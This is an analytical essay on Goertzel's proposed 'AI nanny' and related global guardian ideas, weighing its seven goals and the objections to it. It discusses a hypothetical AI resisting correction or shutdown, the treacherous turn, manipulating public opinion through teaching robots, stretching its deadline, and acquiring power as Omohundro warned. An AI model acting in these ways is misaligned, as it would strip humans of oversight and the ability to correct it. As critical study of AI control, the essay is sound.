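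Yudkowsky also considered a pause before that point, in which an AI that began improving itself very fast would wait for its programmers to catch up on safety. In one version, a system that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day would alert its programmers and stop improving itself once it had made 50,000 within 24 hours. He admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff that came from a few very large improvements. He accepted only a temporary delay and thought a permanent one was probably impossible to justify.

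### Goertzel's steward

Goertzel (2002) argued that a machine which rewrites itself many times may keep very abstract goals, such as creating new patterns, but will probably lose specific ones, such as being good to humans. He therefore expected Yudkowsky's design, which had friendliness to humans as its highest goal, to break down. He did not propose a guardian, but his argument is a reason to want one that changes little. In an exchange on SL4 that May, he conceded that he and Yudkowsky were both relying on rough intuitive arguments, which he compared to the arguments about the stability of weather popular before Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known.

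Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) presented a choice between an "AI Buddha" and an "AI Big Brother". The Buddha would rewrite itself without limit, guided by the values of joy, growth and choice. Big Brother, which he also called the "Singularity Steward", would be somewhat smarter than people and would try to keep both itself and human life much as they were. He preferred the Buddha but thought it even riskier, and he considered engineering a stable machine "a much easier problem".

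He feared that a person of moderate intelligence would eventually be able to destroy all life on Earth. He doubted that people would give up technologies they enjoyed, or that education would make them less violent. He thought technical safeguards would need a worldwide police state, and that rebels would still find ways around them. He suspected that only an AGI could make sense of so much surveillance data. The steward might scan people's brains for dangerous ideas and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of AGI researchers who were determined to start the singularity on their own.

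He thought life under the steward could otherwise be very good. People might live in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, with cheap food and effective medicine. The steward would respect free will and interfere only to prevent risks to humanity's existence. Goertzel contrasted it with the robots in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, which care infinitely about human happiness but not at all about human will. Critics feared something similar from Hibbard's machines.

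The steward would have no fixed term. It would study the singularity slowly with selected scientists, and move towards one only if the vast majority of people agreed. Goertzel mentioned that Hibbard wanted to settle such questions by American-style democracy. Goertzel was unsure that this was the best method, but he did not want one person or a tiny research team to decide either.

In 2004 he still thought of the steward as a fallback. He wanted researchers to experiment first with self-modifying AIs of moderate intelligence to learn whether they tend to become tyrants. The researchers were to build a steward only if the results were frightening. He also saw a political problem, since some power bloc would most likely build the steward to serve its own interests.

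### Bostrom's singleton

The Sysop and the steward are both examples of a singleton, an idea Bostrom was already explaining on a mailing list in 1998. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it by its power to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else.

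Bostrom thought a good singleton could end arms races and prevent one group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. But a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation. People in a badly governed country can emigrate or copy their neighbours, or a neighbour can defeat the country in war, but none of this can happen when one government rules the whole world. Bostrom added that effective enough surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent.

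A deadline like the nanny's would remove that last worry only if the machine's own goals made it step down. A singleton can by definition defeat anyone who challenges it, so nobody outside could enforce the deadline. The wording of its goals is therefore extremely important.

### What the nanny would be

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an essay for the futurist *H+ Magazine*, Goertzel (2011) wrote that he had come "gradually and reluctantly" to think a guardian might be the best solution. He cited no results from the experiments he had called for in 2004. The nanny would restrain the singularity to give people time to work out which kind they wanted and how to bring it about.

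He wanted the nanny to be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. He called this "mildly superhuman", but with a gap that large, people would be unable to check the nanny's reasoning. The nanny would be connected to surveillance systems covering the Internet and the physical world, and to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. It would also control a huge number of robots, including service robots and teachers.

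Its program would contain an explicit list of goals, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel listed seven:

1. A strong inhibition against changing its preset goals.
2. A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence.
3. A mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. A mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
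5. A mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
6. A strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew about the action in advance.
7. A mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

The first two goals fit his 2002 argument. "End disease" and "obey the majority's objections" are specific goals of the kind he expected a self-rewriting machine to lose, so the nanny must not rewrite itself much. But he had also doubted that programmers could build ideas such as "life" and "happiness" directly into a machine, and thought the machine would have to learn them from experience. "Involuntary death" and "a strong majority would oppose" look at least as hard to program, and in 2011 he did not explain how to program them.

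The third goal is odder than the nanny metaphor suggests, because Goertzel's AI would hand control to a more intelligent AI, whereas a human nanny leaves once the children can look after themselves. He hoped that people would by then know how to build a good successor, but the goal requires only that the successor be more intelligent.

The sixth goal gives the public less power than the 2004 proposal did. The steward needed the agreement of the vast majority before it took any step towards the singularity, whereas the nanny can take any action unless a strong majority would object. The nanny can therefore act on any question that divides people fairly evenly.

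| Guardian | Intelligence | Improves itself | When its rule ends | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop (2001) | Far above human | Yes | No set end | Block coercion |
| Singularity Steward (2004) | Somewhat above human | Only against an outside threat | No set end | Prevent dangerous technology |
| Singleton (2005) | Any level | Not specified | Possibly never | Solve problems of global coordination |
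| AI nanny (2011) | Somewhat above human | Only slowly | Within 200 years | Prevent dangerous technology, disease and scarcity |

The Sysop and the nanny differ the most. Both would have enormous power over everyone. The Sysop would use it to protect people from one another while they became superintelligent, while the nanny would use it to keep anyone from creating a superintelligence too soon. Only the nanny would help people who don't yet know how to build a Friendly AI.

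### A laboratory that the public supports

The seven goals can conflict. For example, after the nanny has ruled for 60 years, a laboratory might come close to building a self-improving AI. Eighty per cent of people might want the laboratory to continue because they expect the new AI to give them much better lives, while the nanny estimates a 10 per cent chance that the new AI would destroy civilisation.

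Under the fifth goal, the nanny should close the laboratory because a self-improving AI could soon overpower it, but under the sixth it should not, because 80 per cent of people would oppose the result. The third goal can support either decision. The new machine may be the successor the nanny is looking for, and "within 200 years" allows a handover in year 60, although Goertzel treated the 200 years as a fixed wait when answering a critic. The fourth goal doesn't settle the matter either, because the new machine might cure every disease or kill everyone.

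The nanny therefore has to weigh one goal against another. If it counts the destruction of civilisation as a loss of 100 points, a 10 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 10. The nanny then closes the laboratory if it counts defying the majority as a loss of 5 points, but lets the work continue if it counts it as a loss of 20. Goertzel gave no weights or order of priority, and he called the inhibitions "strong" rather than absolute, so both decisions are consistent with his list.

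The 10 per cent estimate is doubtful because the nanny has to judge a machine that may become far more intelligent than it is. The nanny could judge better if it first made itself more intelligent, but the second goal discourages it from doing so quickly.

The sixth goal also depends on what people are assumed to know. If they hear only that the nanny plans to close the laboratory, 80 per cent object. If they also hear about the risk, perhaps only 40 per cent do, and the inhibition no longer applies. Goertzel wrote that people would know about the action, but did not say whether they would know the reasons for it or how large a "strong" majority has to be.

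A clever nanny might prevent the conflict altogether. It controls the teaching robots, so it could spend 60 years teaching children that such laboratories are wicked, and by then no majority would object to closing one. The seven goals would forbid this only if a strong majority would have opposed the lessons. The nanny could also quietly deny the laboratory powerful computers early on, when few people cared, although its fourth goal is to make computers plentiful.

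The scientists could appeal to the seventh goal and argue that the nanny had misunderstood the fifth. The nanny would have to listen with an open mind, but it could still disagree. If it came to think the goals themselves were badly written, the first goal would discourage it from changing them.

Goertzel called his list highly simplified and said he was describing a general class of systems, so it is reasonable that he left out the weights. But this conflict affects the nanny's central task, which is deciding when to allow a more intelligent AI. If the nanny stopped every laboratory, it would reach year 199 with no successor. It would then have to break the third goal or quickly build a more intelligent machine, whether or not anyone had learned how to make one safe.

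### Five premises and a conclusion

Goertzel based his case for trying to build a nanny on five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
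4. An AI nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology that would very probably start a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He described the first four as empirical and the fifth as a value judgement. He thought recent trends strongly supported the first three and common sense supported the fourth. To illustrate the second, he asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined terrorists, both in 2011 and twenty years later. He concluded that trying to build a nanny was probably a good idea.

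The first three premises support having some kind of guardian, but they support a permanent steward as much as a nanny. They may not even show that a machine should rule. If the problem is that people cannot monitor everything, a more limited remedy is a machine that watches and reports, like Shulman's treaty inspectors, while people control the robots and make the decisions.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because there would be little reason to settle for a nanny if a Friendly AI were as easy to build. The fifth only limits how long the nanny rules, and someone who rejects it could accept the other four and ask for a permanent guardian. Goertzel also has to regard 200 years, about eight generations, as not "very long". This is easier to accept if the nanny ends involuntary death, because the people who agree to the wait would then live to see it end.

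The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that the nanny would be less dangerous than having no nanny. The fourth premise concerns how hard the nanny is to build, and something easy to build can still be very dangerous. For example, if the risk of a catastrophe without a nanny is 0.3 per cent a year, the risk over 200 years is about 45 per cent. If a working nanny cuts the yearly risk to 0.05 per cent, the total falls to under 10 per cent. But the nanny may also go disastrously wrong when it is switched on. With these figures, it is worth building only if the chance of that is below about 39 per cent.

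These figures are invented, and Goertzel gave none of his own. If the second premise is right, the yearly risk without a nanny would keep rising, which strengthens his case. Someone would still have to estimate how likely the nanny is to fail, and his five premises don't help with that.

### Why Goertzel thought the alternatives worse

Goertzel defended the AI nanny largely by comparing it to government. He admitted that he disliked bosses and bureaucracies and that part of him rebelled against the idea. But he thought that without governments the world would fall to gangs of armed thugs, and he saw the nanny as a similar unpleasant necessity. In his account, Stone Age people needed no government because there were few of them and their technology was not very dangerous. Later technology made government both necessary and possible, and he expected it to do the same for the nanny.

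Goertzel doubted that Kurzweil's selective relinquishment would work without an AI nanny to enforce it, because regulators were too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. Kurzweil himself had said the most challenging issue was how finely to divide permitted research from forbidden research. Goertzel expected enforcement to get harder each year, as destructive technology came to require less money and education.

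He thought Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben had no practical way to carry out their broader ban. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to see a fantastic opportunity rather than follow its example. The same rivalry would make it hard for countries to agree on a nanny, since any country that feared losing a race would also fear a machine that somebody else had programmed.

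Goertzel found Yudkowsky's Friendly AI far more appealing than an AI nanny because it could bring about a full singularity and still respect human values. But he wrote that nobody had any idea how to build one, and that it would probably take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. He thought human-level AI could come from a series of moderate breakthroughs combined with ordinary engineering. If so, dangerous machines would arrive before Friendly AI, and the nanny would provide protection in the meantime.

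His friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, thought that machines would almost inevitably replace humanity and that people should learn to welcome it. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis contrasted "Terrans", who put human survival first, with "Cosmists", who see no reason to regret being replaced by more intelligent and perhaps more ethical minds. He later added "Cyborgists", who hope to merge with the machines, but he thought this hope was mostly a delusion. He argued that the known laws of physics would allow a grain of sand to compute far more than the whole human race, so the human part of any merged mind would soon be irrelevant.

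Goertzel answered that something better was not guaranteed to replace humanity, since an accident could destroy all life and intelligence on Earth. This is a good reply because it gives even a Cosmist a reason to want a delay. It does not persuade a Cosmist who thinks each year of human rule is a waste, and Goertzel assumes throughout that what people want should decide the matter.

### A deliberate way to put off the singularity

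Goertzel returned to the AI nanny in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, as part of a debate about *The Singularity* (2010), an article by the philosopher David Chalmers that examined Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers restated his version of the argument, in which human-level AI arrives within centuries, AI above the human level (AI+) follows within decades, and AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse, follows within further decades.

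Each step holds only if nothing prevents it. Chalmers called the possible obstacles "defeaters" and divided them into two kinds. Situational defeaters include catastrophes and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters occur when people or machines could create a more intelligent successor but lose interest or decide against it. Chalmers thought that if no singularity occurred in the next few centuries, a motivational defeater would be the most likely reason.

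In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) offered the nanny as a plausible example of how an intelligence explosion could stop partway. People might come to want one as protection against AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. On Chalmers's scale, the nanny would be an AI+, a machine as far above people as people are above apes. It would interrupt the third step, from AI+ to AI++, by deliberately neither becoming an AI++ nor letting anyone else create one.

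The AI nanny fills a gap in Chalmers's account. It is hard to see why every company, army and hobbyist would lose interest in more intelligent machines at once, and one project that continued would be enough to start the explosion. With a nanny, only its builders have to decide against the singularity, because the nanny imposes their decision on everyone else. Other people's motivation no longer matters, since they may want a superintelligence very much and still be unable to build it.

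The 2012 article also broadened the proposal to include a nanny that might delay the singularity until people better understood how to bring it about safely, or might forestall it "eternally". The second possibility contradicts the fifth premise of 2011, but Goertzel was explaining how a singularity might fail to happen, without necessarily wanting that outcome. Neither version would refute Chalmers, who predicted AI++ only if no defeater prevented it. A permanent nanny would be a permanent defeater, while one that lasted 200 years might only postpone AI++.

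LessWrong's entry on the AI nanny says it could delay the singularity until a fixed date, until certain conditions are met, or forever. A fixed date is simple, but it may arrive before anyone knows how to build a safe successor. Waiting for conditions avoids this problem, but someone has to judge whether people understand the singularity well enough. If the nanny is the judge, a cautious one could keep deciding that they don't, and so become a permanent guardian without changing its goals.

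## Objections to the AI nanny

Goertzel discussed the AI nanny with various people for about a year before he published his essay in September 2011. In it, he answered fourteen of their complaints, none of which he found compelling. Several of his answers depend on his claim that the nanny might be better than the alternatives, though he did not promise that it would be safe.

### Whether anyone could build it

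The simplest objection was that the research is too hard. Goertzel divided this into two possible difficulties, building an AGI slightly above the human level and turning such an AGI into a nanny. He thought people could have a nanny in a couple of decades if they made a concerted effort, which he compared to the Manhattan Project.

Goertzel answered the first part of the complaint with a survey from a 2009 conference on AGI, in which many of the experts thought human-level AGI possible within a few decades. He had carried out the survey with his father and Seth Baum, as he mentioned in *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of that name. People who attend a conference on building AGI are more likely than other researchers to think it possible. Even so, AI's rapid progress since then has made his forecast look much better than the complaint.

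Goertzel's answer to the second part depended on the AGI's design. He expected little trouble with a program like OpenCog, his open-source project, because its programmers write down its goals explicitly. He expected more trouble with a machine that closely imitates the human brain, because its designers might not understand how it works inside. Today's leading systems have the same drawback. They are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and no engineer can open one and edit a list of its goals. By Goertzel's reasoning, turning one into a nanny could be a serious problem.

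### How much of Friendly AI a nanny needs

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in 2012 that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. This challenges Goertzel's fourth premise, that a nanny would be significantly easier to create.

One critic told Goertzel that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. Goertzel called this "wholly implausible". He argued that keeping a machine's goals fixed while it radically rewrites itself raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that anyone who creates something massively more intelligent than themselves faces uncertainty they can hardly reduce. He thought a nanny would largely avoid both problems because it would improve itself only slowly.

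The limit on self-improvement helps with some parts of the Friendly AI problem and does nothing for others.

| Problem | What the limit on self-improvement does |
|---|---|
| Keeping the goals through many rewrites | Largely removes the problem |
| Predicting a mind more intelligent than its designers | Reduces it, though the nanny is still as far above people as people are above apes |
| Stating the goals precisely | Nothing |
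| Making sure the machine has adopted the intended goals | Nothing |
| Preventing the machine from tampering with its reward or measurements | Nothing |
| Getting the machine to accept correction | Nothing |
| Building a safe superintelligence | Postpones it until the handover |

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the limit on rewrites in the first row might help. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goals intact. The goals then have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and about a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10. If the designers had only an even chance of stating the right goals, limiting the rewrites to 10 instead of 1,000 raises the overall chance of success from about 18 per cent to just under 50 per cent. A stricter limit could not raise it above 50 per cent, because limiting rewrites does not make the original goals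 more likely to be right.

Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore seem right that most of the problems remain. But Goertzel could still be right that the nanny is significantly easier to build, because one problem can account for most of the difficulty. He had believed since 2002 that a machine that keeps rewriting itself would probably lose any specific goal, so for him, limiting how much the nanny could rewrite itself removed the hardest problem. Someone who thinks the hardest problem is stating human values precisely will find the nanny almost as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

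The nanny may also find a way around the limit on its intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI reluctant to improve itself quickly might build a copy that lacks this reluctance. Similarly, a nanny with a mandate to end disease could build a separate AI for medical research without limiting how fast it improved, since the second goal restricts only the nanny's own intelligence. The fifth goal would discourage this if the nanny saw the new AI as a threat, but the nanny might expect to control its creation, as human developers expect to control theirs.

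In 2010, Goertzel proposed a partial remedy for changing goals. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, his GOLEM design wraps an AGI in an outer layer that makes only changes it predicts will better serve the original goal. Goertzel argued that such a machine would either keep its goal or stop acting. Stopping is safe for a machine in a laboratory, but after a century under a nanny, people might have no police, factories or hospitals that could run without it. GOLEM would also preserve the original goal even if it was badly written.

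### Whether it would keep its goals

Other critics asked why the nanny would not drop its goals and become a dictator. Goertzel told them not to anthropomorphize, writing that the saying about power corrupting people describes human psychology and is not a general law of intelligent systems. This is a good answer to the worry about corruption. The survey cites studies in which people who feel powerful look down on weaker people and feel less distress at their suffering, but the subjects were humans, whose history gave them reasons to compete for status.

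One commenter under the essay made almost the opposite objection, that a strong inhibition against changing one's goals is incompatible with real intelligence, which needs free thought. The commenter also asked what sort of nanny would have to follow its children's rules. But many very intelligent people have a strong inhibition against killing, and it does not stop them from thinking.

Goertzel himself raised a better objection in his 2015 review. He wrote that OpenCog's formal goals only guide the system, that other processes can help redefine those goals, and that the goals programmers assign might ultimately do no more than get the system started. He was thinking of machines that are free to develop, and he welcomed this as the way minds grow. But the same could happen to a nanny, which has to keep learning about the world for up to 200 years even if it hardly changes its own code. In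 2011 he had named OpenCog as a design that would be fairly easy to make into a nanny.

### Goals that mean something else

Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the nanny's goals perfectly. He pointed to the seventh goal, which tells the nanny to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misinterpreted the others. He also admitted that the nanny might misinterpret this goal. It might, for example, take open-mindedness to mean studying every complaint for thirty years before changing anything.

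Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat a warning by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom about machines that do not share the human idea of time. A machine might accept the reasonable-sounding rule that painlessly killing someone who will die in a microsecond anyway, for the sake of some other good, is not a crime. That rule would become dangerous if the machine could redefine a thousand years as a second. The nanny's deadline of "within 200 years" has the same weakness. A machine that can slow or stop its own clock might count only the time it spends running at full speed, and could then put off the deadline for as long as it chose.

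Goertzel thought it important "to get a feel for its realities" before giving the nanny too much power. A trial in which the nanny monitored a few biology laboratories, with human inspectors checking each alarm, could help find ordinary mistakes. But, as with Hibbard's machines, good behaviour in a trial would be weak evidence of what the nanny would do once it controlled the world's robots.

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. In 2015 Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested studying it with AIs less intelligent than people. Such experiments could show when machines tend to deceive their trainers, but they cannot reproduce the moment when a machine more intelligent than everyone checking it takes charge of everything.

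### "Oops"

One critic asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and Goertzel replied only "Oops."

The answer is candid but understates the problem, because the nanny's goals would make it resist repair. The first goal discourages it from changing its goals. The fifth requires it to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out the others, and an off switch is such a technology. The sixth would help only if a strong majority of people would oppose leaving the nanny as it is. Whoever spotted the flaw would have to use networks the nanny monitors to persuade billions of people that it was defective.

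Being able to correct an AI nanny could matter more than building it well. Suppose a new nanny has a 30 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and people could find and repair two-thirds of such flaws if it let them. The chance of a lasting disaster is 10 per cent with repairs and 30 per cent without. To do as well without repairs, the designers would have to cut the chance of a serious flaw to 10 per cent on their first attempt.

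As one possible remedy, the survey describes making an AGI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware. The AGI would then have no reason to disarm the explosives, so people could use them to stop it in an emergency. But a nanny indifferent to its own destruction may do little to keep terrorists away from the detonator, and whoever holds the detonator can threaten everyone who depends on the nanny.

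### A guardian without rivals

Some critics thought an argument from economics had already shown that any AI would seek power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay in existence, keep its goal and acquire resources, because each makes it more likely to achieve the goal.

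Goertzel called the paper "an instant classic" but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI that has to compete for survival with others about as powerful as itself. He thought they did not apply to an AI nanny, which would have no such rivals unless someone secretly built one or aliens arrived.

However, Omohundro wrote that the drives would appear in systems "of any design", and he began with machines that pursue goals rather than machines that compete. Suppose a nanny with no rivals expects a 90 per cent chance of ending disease if it keeps running and a 20 per cent chance if people switch it off. It has a strong reason to stop them. If taking over more laboratories would raise the 90 per cent to 95, it also has a reason to take them, even if their owners object.

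Goertzel is right that a lack of rivals removes some of the pressure. The nanny would not need to prepare for war against an equal, and natural selection among machines would not favour the greediest. Some of the goals he listed also counteract some of the drives, since the second restrains self-improvement and the sixth might prevent the nanny from seizing things most people want to keep. But other goals strengthen the drives. He wanted the nanny to protect its own goals, and he wrote that its goal content would include staying more powerful than any human for 200 years. Goertzel therefore proposed to program in what Omohundro warned might develop in machines without anyone intending it.

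In a 2015 criticism of Omohundro, Goertzel argued that if powerful AGIs did compete, the winners might be those that did not care about preserving their identity or goals, because they would be freer to design stronger successors. A nanny is designed to keep its goals, so by this reasoning it would tend to lose to a less attached rival and would have to prevent every such rival from appearing.

Goertzel was confident that the AI nanny could recognise a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. When someone asked how, he invited readers to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But people trying to evade the nanny, unlike chimps, could use AIs only slightly less capable than it is. The nanny would also have to catch every rival project. If 100 secret projects a year could each produce a rival, and the nanny caught 99.99 per cent of them, the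 chance that at least one would escape within 200 years is about 86 per cent.

### Who installs it and who holds the password

Goertzel accepted that a nanny would "sort of" require a world government. He could conceive of two ways to get there: one party could build the nanny and install it without asking anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more than they did in 2011. He thought leaders would cooperate more readily once they understood how serious the risks were.

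The first way amounts to overthrowing every other government at once, and a nuclear power that found out beforehand would have a reason to attack. Goertzel later recognised the difficulty. According to the survey, Goertzel and Pitt noted in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that a nanny would have to come to power ethically.

Building the nanny by agreement among governments is more respectable, but governments that could agree to be ruled by a machine could probably also agree to limit dangerous research, and would then need the machine less. Goertzel could answer that one agreement is easier to reach than 200 years of compliance, because after the launch the nanny would enforce the agreement on any government that changed its mind. That enforcement is a real advantage, but it also gives a cautious government a good reason not to sign.

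Critics also worried that the builders would add a secret override so that the nanny obeyed only them. Goertzel answered that this was risky for the builders, which would discourage them, because others who suspected an override might capture them and torture them for the password. This is one of his worst replies, because suspicious people could also torture builders who had no password. Builders who did have one would be safe once the nanny was running, since its surveillance and robots would protect them, so the threat could even encourage builders to hurry.

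His other suggestion, that an open, international and democratic community should develop the nanny, is much better. Outsiders could look for hidden commands, and a team from many countries would find it harder to keep a secret. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the machine was running the published program. If the machine learned most of its behaviour from data, reading the program might not reveal an override.

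Developing the nanny openly would also conflict with its purpose. The nanny is supposed to stop people from building dangerous AI, but an open project would publish much of what they need to build a mildly superhuman AI. A commenter under the essay asked how Goertzel, who was developing OpenCog as open source, expected any single institution to keep control of such technology. Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that there were alternatives to both "throttling AGI development" and plunging recklessly into the unknown, whereas a nanny would throttle development everywhere.

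Hibbard's fear of AI that serves a few people applies fully to the AI nanny. In his 2015 review, Goertzel criticised Bostrom for considering a tightly controlled international project with only a few scientists. He quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and developer of educational technology, who called such an arrangement "the highway to tyranny" and argued that whoever had guns and money would control the few. The nanny's builders would be in the same position as those scientists unless Goertzel's open community worked as he hoped.

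### An odious necessity

When critics called the AI nanny odious, Goertzel agreed, but he again compared it to government and cited Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. He asked for an alternative that was less odious and still moderately realistic.

The comparison supports the idea that somebody has to stop people from killing one another. But Churchill was defending a system in which voters can dismiss their rulers, as British voters had dismissed him in 1945. Governments also depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. The nanny would have its own factories and robots, so people could not stop it by refusing to work.

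By 2015, Goertzel accepted that the nanny would be "in a sense" a kind of police state. He thought it would be very different from historical ones if it combined policing with compassionate ethics, an end to material scarcity and the rational pursuit of a good singularity. In the same discussion, he rejected a ban on all advanced technology, partly because it would require a global police state, which he called ethically questionable and probably unworkable. A superhuman machine might make such a state workable, but answering the ethical objection would still depend on the machine being as compassionate as he hoped. He conceded that his argument for the nanny was not "bulletproof", though he thought it had fewer and smaller holes than Bostrom's main arguments.

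Another objection was that worldwide surveillance would be too hard to build. Goertzel replied that the technology was already advancing quickly, and cited the prediction in David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. He was probably right about the cameras, but mutual surveillance lets citizens watch the police, whereas an AI nanny would watch everyone without people being able to follow its reasoning.

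The cameras and robots would also remain when the nanny's term ended, and its more intelligent successor would inherit them. If the nanny failed early, the first government or gang to take over its network would have the most effective tool of repression ever built. Goertzel's proposal included no plan for dismantling the network.

One reader, commenting under the essay, linked to a longer critique and summarised its argument that dreams of "superhuman patriarchs" legitimise the existing structures of oppression. The charge has some basis. Rulers have often justified their power by comparing their subjects to children, and Goertzel's metaphor extends that comparison to the whole human race. Present-day governments can use the argument that people cannot be trusted with freedom to justify more surveillance, long before a nanny exists. His sixth goal protects what a strong majority wants but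 includes no specific protection for a minority that the majority mistreats.

The nanny would also change the existing order, because plentiful food, housing and medicine would take away much of the power that employers and landlords have over poor people. This would make people freer only if they could refuse the nanny's demands and still receive these things. Goertzel does not include this condition in his list.

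### Too late, too long or permanent

A commenter objected that someone else would build an AGI while Goertzel was still working out how to build a nanny. The commenter expected several rival AGIs to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike. The idea reminded two other commenters of the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which American and Soviet defence computers join forces and use nuclear missiles to make humanity obey.

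The most serious practical objection may be that a nanny would take longer to build than an AGI alone. Its builders would also need limits on its behaviour, worldwide surveillance, robots and some kind of political consent. If the AGI takes 20 years and the rest takes another five, a less careful team has five years to release an AGI without these additions. The nanny's builders can prevent this only if they are more than five years ahead or can do most of the other work in advance. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Goertzel and Pitt recognised that a dramatically self-improving AGI might be easier to create than a constrained nanny.

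In 2015 Goertzel suggested that something like an AI nanny might emerge partly by itself, as various groups used AI to monitor Internet activity. This would save time, but nobody would have given the system his seven goals or set a date for its control to end.

Goertzel admitted that he had chosen the somewhat arbitrary figure of 200 years for convenience. One critic pointed out that people might learn to build a Friendly superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He replied that if the nanny was working well, nobody would die in the meantime and people would be having a pretty good time, and that patience is a virtue. But a working nanny could still fail later. If the risk of a catastrophe under its rule is 0.05 per cent a year, the 180 unnecessary years add a risk of about 9 per cent. It would be better to let the nanny hand over control early, as the words "within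 200 years" already allow.

Another critic asked what would happen if the 200 years passed before anyone had solved the hard problems. Goertzel suggested launching the nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. This contradicts the third goal, which requires a handover to a more intelligent AI. It also makes a permanent guardian more likely. By then everyone born after the launch would have grown up with the nanny's teaching robots, and anyone who remembered another system would have lived under the nanny for two centuries. Each renewal would be easier to justify than the last, although Goertzel's fifth premise is that a permanent restriction is undesirable.

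When asked what would come after the 200 years, he said he had no idea, and that this was the point, because people would know far more about what was possible after two centuries of research. He hoped to make several copies of himself, some of which would stay much as he was while others gradually merged with vastly powerful AI minds.

Much of the research on safe superintelligence may require experiments with the machines the nanny is meant to prevent. In 2004 Goertzel wanted such experiments done before anyone built a guardian. A strict nanny would forbid many of them, and people might know little more about safe superintelligence in its 200th year than in its 20th. A lenient one would allow them, leaving some of the danger it was built to remove. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how well the nanny can tell useful experiments from dangerous ones. Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment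 required human regulators to make the same distinction.

### The survey's verdict

In a short section of their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that an "AGI Nanny" would need precisely specified goals, so that it would stop other AGIs from taking control without harming human interests itself. They were unsure how much easier these goals would be to define than those of a less restricted AGI. They wrote that the proposal seemed to have promise, but that "it is unclear whether it can be made to work".

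They left the AI nanny off their list of the most promising proposals, which included regulation and several ways of confining or weakening an AGI. Yet they acknowledged that confinement and similar methods do not stop other people from creating unsafe AGIs, which is the problem the nanny is meant to solve. The nanny would be more useful than their preferred methods if it worked, but they doubted whether anyone could make it work safely.

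### Whether regulation concentrates power less

Critics of the nanny often assume that ordinary regulation would leave power more widely spread. This is true of some proposals more than others.

| Proposal | Who would hold the most power | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, single project | One national government | Its voters, if the government still needs their cooperation |
| Hibbard, licensed projects | Several companies and the agency that licenses them | Voters, courts and competitors |
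| Hughes | Transnational agencies and the states behind them | Member states that withdraw or stop paying |
| McGinnis | The builders of the first successful Friendly AI | Whoever can still control the AI or its builders |
| Goertzel and Pitt, open source | Whoever has the most computers and skill | Rivals with the same software |
| AI nanny | One machine, or anyone with a secret override | Probably nobody until it steps down |
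| Yudkowsky's Sysop | One superintelligence | Nobody |

An AI nanny's mistakes would be harder to correct than a licensing agency's. An agency can do a lot of harm, but people can appeal its decisions and a new government can replace its staff. If it wrongly closes a laboratory in one country, researchers elsewhere can continue the work and show that the agency was wrong. The nanny would have jurisdiction everywhere, so no researchers could continue work that it had wrongly stopped.

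The same freedom makes national regulation less effective. In 2015 Goertzel thought regulating AGI would be much harder than regulating nuclear weapons, which already seemed to strain the global political system. A treaty with strong enough inspectors might close the gaps in regulation between countries, but it would also move power from national governments to the inspectors, who would need powers closer to the AI nanny's to do more of its job.

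A single government project would concentrate power in a different way. If the United States owned the only advanced AI, its voters could try to control it through elections that officials have to respect, but they are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. The nanny's sixth goal at least gives everyone a say, since it refers to a strong majority of all humans, but only the nanny can enforce it.

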